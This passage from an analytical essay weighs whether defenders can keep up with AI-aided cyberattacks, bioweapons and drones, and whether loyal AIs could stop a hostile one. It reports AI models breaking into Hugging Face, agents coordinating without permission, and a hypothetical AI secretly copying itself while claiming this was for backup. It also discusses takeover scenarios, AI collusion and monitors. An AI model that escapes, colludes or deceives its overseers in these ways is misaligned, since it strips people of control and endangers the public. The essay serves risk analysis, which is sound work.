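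The NCSC responded the same day with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards, but expects that defenders could detect such attacks. It also told organizations to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online and to patch the rest within hours instead of days.

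That advice is hard to reconcile with Chismon's warning. An organization that installs every update within hours has little time to check whether the update will break something, and checking carefully gives attackers more time. Organizations with modern systems, automatic tests and skilled staff are best able to do both, and they were already the best defended.

### Organizations that patch slowly

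A hidden flaw does no harm until somebody finds it. Once a company discloses and fixes a flaw, customers who install the fix are safer, but those who don't are in more danger because attackers now know about it too.

A simplified example shows how AI could widen the gap. For each disclosed flaw, an organization is exposed for

days exposed = days until it installs the fix − days until attackers can use the flaw

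or for no days at all if it installs the fix first. Suppose attackers need 20 days to prepare an attack. A bank that installs fixes in 5 days is never exposed, while a hospital that takes 60 days is exposed for 40. Now suppose AI cuts the attackers' preparation to 2 days and doubles the number of flaws that companies disclose. For every flaw there used to be, the bank is now exposed for 6 days in total (2 × 3) and the hospital for 116 (2 × 58). The bank can get back to zero by installing fixes within 2 days. The hospital would have to become thirty times faster.

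The example may overstate the present danger, since attackers have not yet exploited more of the Glasswing companies' flaws, even though many more are public. That will probably change once attacks no longer depend on scarce human effort, because the owner of an agent that can attack thousands of organizations has less reason to concentrate on the few most profitable flaws.

Slow patching is common even among important organizations. Martin reports the NCSC's finding that hackers linked to foreign governments often exploit flaws that already have a fix. Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", when organizations kept running old systems that their makers no longer supported. Such systems may no longer get fixes, in which case updating faster would not help. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI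 against known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028, including in essential services such as power and water.

This inequality matters for AI takeover because an attacker can choose its victims. A hostile AI could gain money and computing power without breaking into Google or Microsoft if it could take a little from each of many poorly protected organizations. It might also reach a well-defended target through a weaker supplier. But the best-protected organizations may be the ones an AI would most need to control, including armies and the companies that run the largest data centers. Breaking into thousands of smaller organizations would also give people many more chances to notice the attacks.

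### How a head start is meant to help

Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders a powerful model before attackers had one. If a developer releases such a model to everyone at once, both sides start searching for flaws on the same day, and defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and distribute the fix before attackers find and exploit it. With early access, defenders can remove many flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

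A head start gives defenders less time than it seems to, because a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Anthropic describes the industry's usual practice as disclosing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix is available if that comes sooner. Suppose attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders do. A flaw that defenders find on the first day becomes public within three months, which leaves users at least three months to install the fix. If defenders find a flaw in the fourth month and take the full 90 days, attackers will have the model before the flaw becomes public and may already have found it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first weeks of searching, and fixing flaws faster can help as much as a longer head start.

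The benefit spreads well beyond the companies with access. Their operating systems, browsers and network equipment run in organizations everywhere, so one repair can protect millions of users. Mosk also found that the AI's arrival had an unexpected effect on independent researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws in other companies' software and did not have Mythos. It led them to search software where the AI was not yet in use. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, probably because they were now competing with Mythos, but about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China.

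Chinese and Russian companies could not get early access, and Mosk warns that if developers keep releasing models this way, a country's security will depend partly on whether it has access to them. Unequal access weakens defense against hostile AI, which could use computers in any country. Early access also does little for an organization whose main problem is old equipment or exposed passwords. Most of the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November relied on familiar weaknesses, which attackers could find without the most advanced models.

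Defenders also need a new head start with each generation of models. In April, Mythos completed an AISI test, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, AISI reported that models OpenAI had already released, with safeguards against this kind of use, succeeded in every completed run of a harder test. The NCSC expects models that anyone can download, which trail the best by a few months, to reach a similar level during 2027. Users can remove the safeguards from downloaded models, so after that defenders will have to rely on the repairs they have already made.

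### Who gains, and for how long?

Large software companies gained the most from AI through the summer of 2026. They found and fixed far more flaws, and attackers did not noticeably step up exploitation in response. Since September, attackers have gained against organizations that neglect basic security. These changes affected different groups at the same time, so a single verdict for attackers or defenders would leave out most of what matters.

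The NCSC also expects the balance to change over time. According to Martin, Chismon thinks AI will probably help attackers more in the short term because automated defense isn't ready. Yet the annual review predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Martin reports that the agency expects this because defenders own their systems. They can place sensors in them, redesign them and decide what counts as normal behavior, while intruders have to work in an environment someone else controls. This agrees with the scaling model, in which more searching by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

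Defenders have to pay for this advantage. Britain has set aside £70 million for a center that will use AI to look for flaws across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. An early pilot on government networks found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical. Repairing or replacing the affected systems is harder than finding the problems, and Martin reports that Chismon thinks no one has yet solved how to make defensive agents safe enough to act on their own.

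The most dangerous period will probably begin when attackers can freely use models as good as the best of late 2026, which could happen in 2027. It may be short for well-run organizations, but for those that depend on systems they can't patch, it will last until they replace those systems. An AI looking for easy victims would have all that time to find them.

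## Could defense hold against AI-aided attacks in biology and in war?

A software company can write a fix once and send it to millions of customers the same day. AI might help people design vaccines, air filters and air-defense missiles much faster, but factories still have to make each one, and someone has to deliver it where it's needed.

Manufacturing also slows an attacker who needs drones or missiles, but a contagious pathogen copies itself. If infections double every three days, and neither immunity nor caution slows the spread, a defense that arrives a month late faces an outbreak about a thousand times as large (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

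### The case that attackers are ahead in biology

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has some hope that defenders can keep up in computer security but is less hopeful about biology. After a biological attack, somebody has to detect the disease, and governments then have to organize vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Amodei thinks much of the damage would happen before they could do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also contrasts fast-spreading pathogens with slow cures, and notes that many viruses still have no cure.

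Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a RAND study that found that attackers have the advantage in biology, and they warn that AI may increase it. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, Stephen Turner's summary of the study, gives four reasons: diseases spread faster than countermeasures, attacks cost less than defenses, attackers can pick one threat while defenders must prepare for all of them, and attackers can fail and try again. Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, but these advantages may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

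Comparing the cost of a biological attack with the cost of defense exaggerates the attacker's advantage. An attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while producing and storing vaccines for a whole population costs billions. But the figure for the attack leaves out failed attempts and rare expertise, and the spending on defense protects against every attacker at once, as well as against natural epidemics. A hostile AI that has to avoid discovery also benefits less from being able to fail repeatedly.

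Amodei worries mainly about people who misuse AI. Someone able to cause an epidemic today has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose, so few people with the skill want to kill at random. AI could give the skill to people who do want to. Amodei concedes that such people may lack the patience for months of work, or may not want a weapon that could infect them, but he calls this "very flimsy protection".

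A hostile AI could start with both the skill and the motive to attack, but it would need human workers for physical tasks. While it depended on them, it might gain more from a credible threat than from an attack.

### Does AI help people do laboratory work?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks requiring skills that are useful in medical research but could also be misused.

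The main measure was whether a participant completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), so AI did not significantly help. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. People with AI also got further through most of the tasks. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that AI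 might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, although the two sets of tests used different tasks.

Both groups of beginners rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that they failed partly because they lacked practical skills that are easier to learn by watching. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND read the participants' conversations with the AI models and found another cause, which was that the models often gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that 2026 models are more accurate. Better models can remove that obstacle, but they may do less for people who know what to do but can't do it.

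AI already helps beginners much more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The AI models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

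Skilled users would probably get more help from AI than beginners. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognize a wrong answer and know what to ask next. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts therefore matters more than help for beginners, and will come first. The obstacles that stop beginners may also be shrinking. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns governments against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for protection.

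Automation could further reduce the need for experience. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment from plain-language requests. People still had to build it, restock it and repair some failures, and Turner stresses that its demonstrations don't establish that a novice could do dangerous work there. For a hostile AI, such laboratories could matter more than any help to beginners, because the AI mainly lacks a way to do physical work. Defense would then include rules about who may use an automated laboratory and human checks on what it makes.

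The danger would probably grow more slowly than AI's usefulness in the laboratory, because an attacker also needs materials and a motive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial like Hong's found that AI made novices five times as successful.

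### Preparing before an outbreak

Attackers gain the most from speed when defenders start work only after an attack. Masks already in a warehouse can reach people in days. *The Four Pillars* presents a plan based on preparing in advance, with protective equipment, clean indoor spaces, early detection and rapid development of medicines. The plan doesn't depend on predicting the disease, because every pathogen has to enter the body to do harm, and one that causes a catastrophe has to spread widely, which gives people a chance to detect it.

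The central item is a reusable rubber mask with replaceable filters. A good one has a protection factor of at least 100, which means that it lets in no more than one particle in a hundred. If it also filters the air people breathe out, and everyone wears one, the two effects multiply:

100 × 100 = 10,000

This might be enough to stop any disease from spreading between people through the air. But the calculation assumes that people keep their masks on. A worker who removes a mask with a factor of 100 for 5 percent of the time in contaminated air has an overall protection factor of only about 17:

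1 / (0.95/100 + 0.05) ≈ 17

Masks therefore work much better when people also have clean rooms in which to eat and sleep.

By various estimates, 12 million to 45 million American workers would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running. At $50 each, 40 million masks would cost $2 billion. *The Four Pillars* also gives a cheaper target of 30 million masks for less than $500 million by the end of 2027. That is about $17 each, slightly below the typical $20 to $80, so the target depends on large orders bringing the price down. Either sum is small for the US government, which spends more on a single bomber.

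In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) examined similar defenses against three near-worst-case outbreaks. For a disease that spreads fast, they recommend masks for essential workers and enough air cleaning in their workplaces to match 2.5 complete changes of air an hour. For one that infects people long before they show symptoms, they would add constant monitoring of wastewater at ten major airports and of nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Laboratories would read all the genetic material in these samples, so they could detect a disease nobody had thought to test for.

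Early warning can leave useful time to respond even to a fast-spreading disease. *The Four Pillars* sets the goal of detecting any new pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1 percent of the population. If infections doubled every three days, the disease would need about nine more doublings, or 27 days, to infect half the population. In that time, countries could distribute masks they already had, but could hardly develop, test and manufacture a new vaccine.

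Patel and colleagues conclude that physical defenses are plausible for all three outbreaks. They are least sure about the third, in which the pathogen also multiplies and persists in the environment. People would then need sealed shelters with filtered air, and full protective suits to go outside. Patel and colleagues recommend building and testing prototypes of this equipment first. Throughout, they assume an almost ideal response, in which officials act quickly and the public follows their advice. Their study is good evidence that enough equipment could protect a country, but it provides no evidence that governments would buy the equipment or that people would use it.

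AI could help most with detection and medicine. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects AI to find unusual patterns in human, animal and plant health records, speed up the design of treatments, and help investigators decide whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. The risk of being identified could deter governments and some terrorists, but it would deter a hostile AI only if people could shut the AI down after identifying it.

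Prevention would remain the cheapest defense, but it has large gaps. Amodei cites a test by MIT researchers in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order they should have refused, and notes that no US federal law requires them to screen orders. Bengio and colleagues report that a survey of 375 AI tools for biology found safeguards on only 3 percent. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August that proposes nine measures to limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, said AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. She would restrict the riskiest data but let legitimate scientists use it, so that medical research isn't held up. The report also treats preparation as deterrence, since attackers have less reason to attempt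 an attack that a country is ready for.

Amodei and *The Four Pillars* disagree more about whether people will prepare in time than about biology. Both accept that an unprepared society would respond too slowly. Amodei also recommends monitoring, air purification and better protective equipment, but for now he would rely mainly on prevention. The optimistic case requires countries to spend a few billion dollars before an emergency and to keep replacing expired supplies even if no attack comes.

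### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

Researchers can't run randomized trials of war, so arguments about AI in combat depend more on models, past conflicts and guesses about future weapons. Lohn notes that defense has historically had the advantage in war generally. Amodei fears that AI could overturn this, because millions or billions of armed drones controlled by powerful AI could be "an unbeatable army". He also credits drones with a key role in Ukraine's defense against Russia.

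Whether drones favor the attacker or the defender depends largely on what it costs to stop one. If an attacker sends 1,000 drones that cost $30,000 each, and the defender can stop each one only with a $1 million missile, the attack costs $30 million and the defense $1 billion, a ratio of about 1:33. If AI could guide a $5,000 interceptor drone accurately enough to do the same job, the defense would cost $5 million and the ratio would be 6:1. Better guidance could also help attacking drones dodge, so neither ratio would stay fixed for long.

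Garfinkel and Dafoe found that growing forces eventually favor defenders, but this is only partly reassuring about drones because their model assumes that both sides grow together. Amodei fears that one country's AI would make its drones better, faster to build and harder to jam while its opponents fell behind. Factories limit how quickly this could happen, because a country can copy better software to every drone it owns overnight but still has to manufacture any additional drones.

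A new AI would own no drone factories, so it would have to break into other people's weapons or persuade governments to let it command them. A fleet bought for defense would be as useful to it as any other. If one program controlled every interceptor in a country, a single flaw in that program could turn the whole fleet against its owners. Several independent control systems would be safer, though they would make the fleet harder to coordinate.

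### How a shield can make a first strike tempting

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which a better defense can increase the danger of war. Each nuclear power deters the others because it could still retaliate after an attack, and a defense that blocked retaliation would weaken that deterrence. During the Cold War, the United States tried to escape mutual deterrence with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to intercept Soviet missiles. As *Superintelligence Strategy* recounts, the program never produced a shield that could stop every missile.

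An imperfect shield can be worse than none. Suppose two countries, A and B, have 1,000 nuclear warheads each. If A strikes first, it can destroy 900 of B's warheads, and B will fire the remaining 100 in return. A is considering a shield that could stop 100 warheads.

| | Warheads that hit A without a shield | Warheads that hit A with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks first with everything | 1,000 | 900 |
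| A attacks first and B retaliates | 100 | 0 |

The shield would barely protect A if B attacked first, because 900 warheads would destroy the country as surely as 1,000. It protects A only if A has already destroyed most of B's weapons. Even if A built the shield purely for defense, B would have reason to fear a first strike and might build more warheads or prepare to fire at the first sign of attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in a 1972 treaty partly to avoid this.

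Real governments can't count on numbers like these. Submarines are hard to find, and no leader could test a shield against a full attack before relying on it. AI could make a first strike look more promising by helping to locate hidden missiles or guide interceptors. If Fearon is right that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligent AI, most weapons would survive and there would be little temptation to strike first. But leaders might still strike if they wrongly believed their AI had made those weapons vulnerable. An opponent that kept its missiles ready to fire within minutes would also be more vulnerable to false alarms. A hostile AI that could fake a warning might start a war that no government wanted.

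### Speeding up protection first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. Its appeal is partly political. Moulange writes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that restrictions on AI are unpalatable at best and sometimes seem impossible, so many people turn instead to using advanced AI for safety and security. Protective technologies also work without agreement about who the attacker will be, since a mask filters air the same way whether a terrorist, a government or an AI started the outbreak.

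The essay that introduced Countryland and Nationplace objects to relying on this approach, especially in its "naive" form, which treats safety as mainly a matter of inventing defensive technologies. The essay gives missile defense as an example of a protective technology that can make war more likely. Whether a defense keeps the peace depends mostly on how rivals respond to it, so alliances, treaties and institutions that investigate threats deserve more effort than they get. The essay also expresses doubt that better defenses will do much to stop great powers from using AI and biotechnology against each other.

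This objection is much stronger for some defenses than for others. A missile shield, or a vaccine that one country keeps to itself, can make its owner more willing to attack by protecting it from the consequences. Masks, clean air and disease monitoring carry less of this risk if many countries have them, because no country is then protected alone. The stated goal of *The Four Pillars* is to protect most of the world's essential workers, which fits this condition better than a purely national stockpile would. The Countryland essay also describes careful defensive acceleration as more promising in biotechnology than in most fields.

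Agreeing that society should be more resilient is easier than paying for it. Bengio and colleagues point out that everyone shares the benefits, so each company or government has a reason to spend too little and let others pay. Governments could respond with tax credits, or by promising to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Such promises can help a factory open sooner, but it still has to make enough masks, filters or interceptors before an attacker is ready.

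## Would AIs built to defend people stop a hostile AI?

Masks, software fixes and interceptor drones help protect people whoever the attacker is. Some researchers expect a more direct defense, in which other AIs find a hostile AI and stop it. In a January 2024 interview for TIME, the journalist Billy Perrigo asked Yann LeCun, who co-wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate built that goal into an AI. As Perrigo reports in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI". He said that whether an AI behaved badly by accident or by design, there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as police and armies deal with dangerous people.

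Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force. LeCun wants nearly the opposite for AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he calls the concentration of power in a few companies' private AI systems a much bigger danger than anything else, and he opposes restricting access to AI for safety's sake. If nearly everyone has powerful AI, both defenders and attackers will have a lot of it, so the comparison with the police works only if there is some other reason to expect the good AIs to be stronger. The most plausible reason is that they would have the support of most people and the use of most of the world's computers.

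LeCun's claim holds only if the defending AIs are loyal, strong enough to beat the attacker, fast enough to do it before the harm is permanent, and permitted to act.

### Building a loyal defender

LeCun treats loyalty as a design decision. He told Perrigo that AIs will be "subservient to us" because people set their goals, and that nobody would buy an AI with a drive to dominate. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023) includes an earlier version of this argument, in which LeCun wrote that AIs would want to take over only if people designed them to, and that "we will obviously design them to not do so." He thought the worst that could happen was that nobody would find a way to make such AIs safe, and then nobody would deploy them.

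The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks people could learn to build powerful, callous AIs before anyone knows how to build friendly ones. In 2022 LeCun published a plan for building AI that can understand the world, make plans and recover when those plans fail. Only a few sentences of it deal with how to make such an AI care about people. Byrnes's *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that following those sentences would probably produce an AI with no regard for human welfare. If researchers solved every other part of the plan first, they would be able to build callous AIs and might even have published the method. The bad AIs would then win, he argues, because there would be no good AIs to oppose them.

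Byrnes accepts that kind AIs are probably possible, since people have brains and are sometimes kind. But he thinks kindness may require growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which would be hard to arrange for an AI.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on LeCun's assurance that people wouldn't deploy an unsafe AI. That summer, models from four leading companies reached real-world systems during tests of their hacking ability, and the companies kept selling AI agents. LeCun could answer that today's language models are not the kind of AI he has in mind. In April he said that within five years researchers might, "at the very best", be convinced they were on a good path toward human intelligence (Brown University, 2026). But in AISI's December test, language models took control of a small simulated company network that nobody was actively defending. Language models may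 therefore be both the first AIs that people need to defend themselves against and the AIs that defend them.

A defensive AI can be useful even if it doesn't love humanity, as long as it exposes or blocks the hostile AI and doesn't join it. A lot therefore depends on whether AIs would side with each other.

### Collusion and rivalry

In Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks a balance of power among AIs would not protect people if the AIs have aims that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate. Many people expect such a balance to keep them safe because so many companies and governments would have AI that no single system could defeat the rest. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about military technology. But if the AIs coordinated, the balance that matters would be between all the AIs and all the people, and every defensive AI would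 strengthen the attackers. People could shut down any AI they caught conspiring, but they might then get little use out of their own servers and robots.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in 2025, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal and design a joint successor called Consensus-1, even though their governments regard them as rivals. Both governments believe that Consensus-1 serves them, but it later kills nearly everyone.

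Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can make such deals difficult. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he disputes the common assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one. A conspiracy fails if a member defects, and it becomes harder to hold together as it gains members and as they differ more in abilities, knowledge and roles. People can also limit what the AIs can tell each other. They can have some AIs propose plans and reward others for each fault they find.

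A simple calculation shows why numbers and variety both matter. Suppose a plot needs the silence of n AIs, and each has an independent probability r of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If each AI independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing the secret, ten AIs keep it 90 percent of the time, a hundred keep it 37 percent of the time, and five hundred keep it less than 1 percent of the time. But five hundred copies of one model would probably all make the same choice in the same situation. If they did, they would keep the secret 99 percent of the time, the same as a single AI. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the AIs being different from one another, and it isn't clear how different today's are, since a few companies make most of the leading models and train them on much of the same text.

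AIs that conspire would also need to trust each other. Karnofsky suggests that they could email each other, but a person could pose as an AI and join the conversation. To guard against this, AIs would need a way to check each other's aims, and people might use the same method to check whether an AI is loyal. Copies of one model need such a method less, because each can guess the others' aims from its own.

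The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin would go further and set AIs against each other. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he proposes that each AI have a verifiable registered identity, so it has a reputation to lose. AIs would earn rewards, such as more memory or computing power, for exposing other AIs' misconduct. Brin's model is human society, where people have limited the power of the strong largely by letting them compete and hold each other to account, as when a citizen who can't out-argue a clever lawyer hires another lawyer.

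Whether an AI takes the reward depends on what it expects from the plot. If a takeover would be worth V to it and has a probability p of succeeding, and if reporting the plot earns a reward R, then it does better by reporting when

R > p × V

Secrecy connects Brin's proposal to Drexler's. If a plot among a hundred varied AIs has at most a 37 percent chance of staying secret, then p can be no higher than 0.37, and people would have to offer an AI at most 37 percent of what it hopes to gain. With five hundred varied AIs, less than 1 percent would be enough. So the more varied the AIs are, the less people have to offer for their cooperation. The AI also has to believe that people will keep their promise, and people have to be able to check its report, since an AI could earn the reward by framing a rival.

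METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had coordinated with each other without permission during a test. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's worry about similar AIs, but it does not test Drexler's proposal, because the agents all came from one company. The agents also were not plotting to take power.

### What the law lets a defender do

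The law may prevent even a loyal AI from stopping a hostile one. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a 2025 analysis from the Existential Risk Observatory written partly with AI, points out that a defensive AI that follows its owners' wishes belongs to people or companies that have to obey the law. A hostile AI can break into servers, deceive people and hire helpers with stolen money. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says that a person who did what OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, would have committed a felony. A defensive AI that chased an intruder into another company's computers might commit the same crime.

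The Observatory compares defensive AIs to the organizations that already protect people from each other: private security companies, the police, the army, the security services and a sovereign. Each works under different rules. A security guard can throw an intruder out of a client's building but can't search the building next door, which the police can do if a court allows it. The Observatory thinks the first four kinds of AI would have to answer reliably to a country's political leaders. An AI that acted as a sovereign might need a democratic mandate of its own, and nobody knows whether voters would accept that.

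A defensive AI can lawfully stop a hostile AI if the hostile AI's owner agrees. If the owner refuses, perhaps only an official police AI could act, and only against an AI that was breaking the law in a country where the police had authority. It could not lawfully stop an AI that gained power without breaking any law. Some owners might want their AI to take over, perhaps because they fear that a rival's AI will do it first.

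In one of the Observatory's examples, an imaginary AI called LogiCore-7 manages part of a logistics network. It secretly wants more control, so it uses its legitimate access to store copies of itself in neighboring systems and describes them as protection against breakdowns. Security systems eventually notice the pattern, and people shut LogiCore-7 down. If its owner had believed LogiCore-7's explanation, a defensive AI belonging to another company could have warned the owner but would have had no right to delete the copies.

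Defenders who obey the law can have money, staff, public trust and the help of the authorities, and they don't need to hide. The law also restricts pursuing a hostile AI much more than defending one's own computers. A company needs nobody's permission to remove an intruder from its own machines, and a firm that rents out servers can usually cut off a customer who breaks the rules. If most owners protected their machines well, a hostile AI would have few places to go, and defenders would seldom need to pursue it. Legal limits matter most when the AI finds an owner who is careless or willing to host it, or a country that won't cooperate.

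Governments could pass laws giving defensive AIs wider powers. The Observatory warns that such laws might themselves threaten people or make their lives worse, and would be hard to pass before the public understood the danger. If defensive AIs could enter any computer in pursuit of a hostile AI, the hostile AI would also gain a great deal by stealing that access.

### Acting in time

According to Rep. Lieu's office, the OpenAI models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Delays like this could matter a lot if an AI were copying itself. Suppose a hostile AI starts on 100 stolen servers and doubles the number every day. It would have 1,600 after four days and about 1.6 million after two weeks. A real AI would probably run short of easy targets long before then, but ten more days of growth might still overwhelm a defense that was adequate on the fourth day.

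Companies are responding by using AI to monitor other AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face break-in. An AI monitor follows the agents' reasoning, and the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." Other developers are also experimenting with systems that detect suspicious behavior, stop the agents and take away the computers they need. Several layers of defense are necessary because a strong AI runs on many machines at once, so switching off one machine would not stop it.

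Automatic shutdown removes the delay of asking a person, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. Suppose a company runs a million agents, one of them hostile, and its monitor catches 99 percent of hostile agents and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The monitor will flag about 1,000 harmless agents along with the hostile one, and a company that shut them all down every day would soon turn the monitor off. If a second monitor with the same accuracy but independent mistakes checks each alarm, only about one harmless agent will still be flagged. Two copies of the same monitor would make the same mistakes, so variety is as useful here as it is against collusion.

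Governments would be slower than companies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most urgent needs was to find out who was behind the attack, because an international response depended on it. A government that mistook a rogue AI for a foreign army could waste the most important days or start a war.

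A defender also has to wait for an attack. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which many people have powerful, obedient AIs. Vicious people order theirs to attack first, while better people hope for peace. The AIs' obedience would then make matters worse, because the attackers' AIs would obey too.

### A few bad AIs against many good ones

Byrnes makes the most direct case against LeCun in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He argues that a few uncontrolled AIs could do harm that many good ones can't prevent, because destroying something is often easier than protecting it, and good AIs can't call back a nuclear missile or a released virus. The people in charge of good AIs may also be too cautious, too law-abiding or too distrustful of their own systems to use them forcefully.

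A hostile AI might not need to destroy much to take control. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* considers an AI that kills 1 percent of the world's population, about 80 million people, and frightens the rest into submission. To rule this out, defenders would have to secure, among other things, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, nuclear power plants and self-driving cars.

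*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* argues that an AI guarding a house can't just wait at the door, because an attacker could cut off the electricity or damage the guard's hardware from a distance. To be certain of protecting the house, the guard would have to watch and control a huge part of the world. This is a serious problem for LeCun's idea, because a defender with that much control would be close to dominance itself, and people would be relying entirely on its loyalty.

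Thiessen's conclusion follows only if the defense has to be perfect. Police can't prevent every murder, yet murderers don't take over countries. The best reply to Byrnes is similar: good AIs can fail to prevent some harm as long as they stop bad AIs from using it to gain control, and they can do much of this while the bad ones are still weak. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that humanity could survive even a superintelligence with hostile aims. A reader of his essay objects that the good AIs would need to have a defense against every catastrophic technology ready in time. That standard is right for weapons that could kill nearly everyone, but it is too strict for lesser attacks, because survivors could still find the AI's computers and turn them off.

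In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects most of humanity with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) asks what would happen if both sides had AI "superpowers" instead of only the attacker. Defenders could then use theirs to look for new diseases and prepare against them, and he considers the catastrophe far from certain. But the advanced AI that people have in the scenario isn't loyal, since the two strongest systems have joined forces against them. Buterin's reply therefore answers Byrnes's argument about strength better than Karnofsky's about collusion.

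Good AIs also don't have to be the smartest, although LeCun assumed that they would be. After the queen-odds games, titotal suggested that a weaker AI that people can control might beat a stronger one if the weaker AI had far more resources. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) gives a practical reason to think so. A rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines and fight their defenses to keep it, while a controlled AI could have whole data centers to itself. If the rogue had 10,000 chips and the defenders had a million, the rogue would have to get a hundred times as much out of each chip to match them.

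This advantage matters most when extra computing power increases ability, as it does when defenders search for software flaws or look through network records for an intruder. It matters less when the attacker needs only one good idea. The chess results are also a reason for caution, because an engine that had learned how people play could overcome a much larger handicap than titotal's first games suggested. One reader of the Observatory's analysis thinks that defenses like those Buterin favors would work against AIs of roughly human ability but not against a system that could plan and invent at a truly superhuman level. Against such a system, the defenses would give people some extra months or years, which might still be enough time to build better defenders.

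### When a hostile AI has already spread

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who studied whether AI could cause human extinction, also examined what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had already copied itself around the world. He considered only measures that could work globally, that the country might carry out alone, and that it could start at short notice.

| Option | Likely effect on the AI | Cost and risk |
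|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which send out pulses that can damage electronics | Very uncertain, because buildings and modern electronics have some protection | Massive damage to power and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Could slow its spread and disrupt its coordination, but would not remove it | Severe economic harm and danger to essential services |
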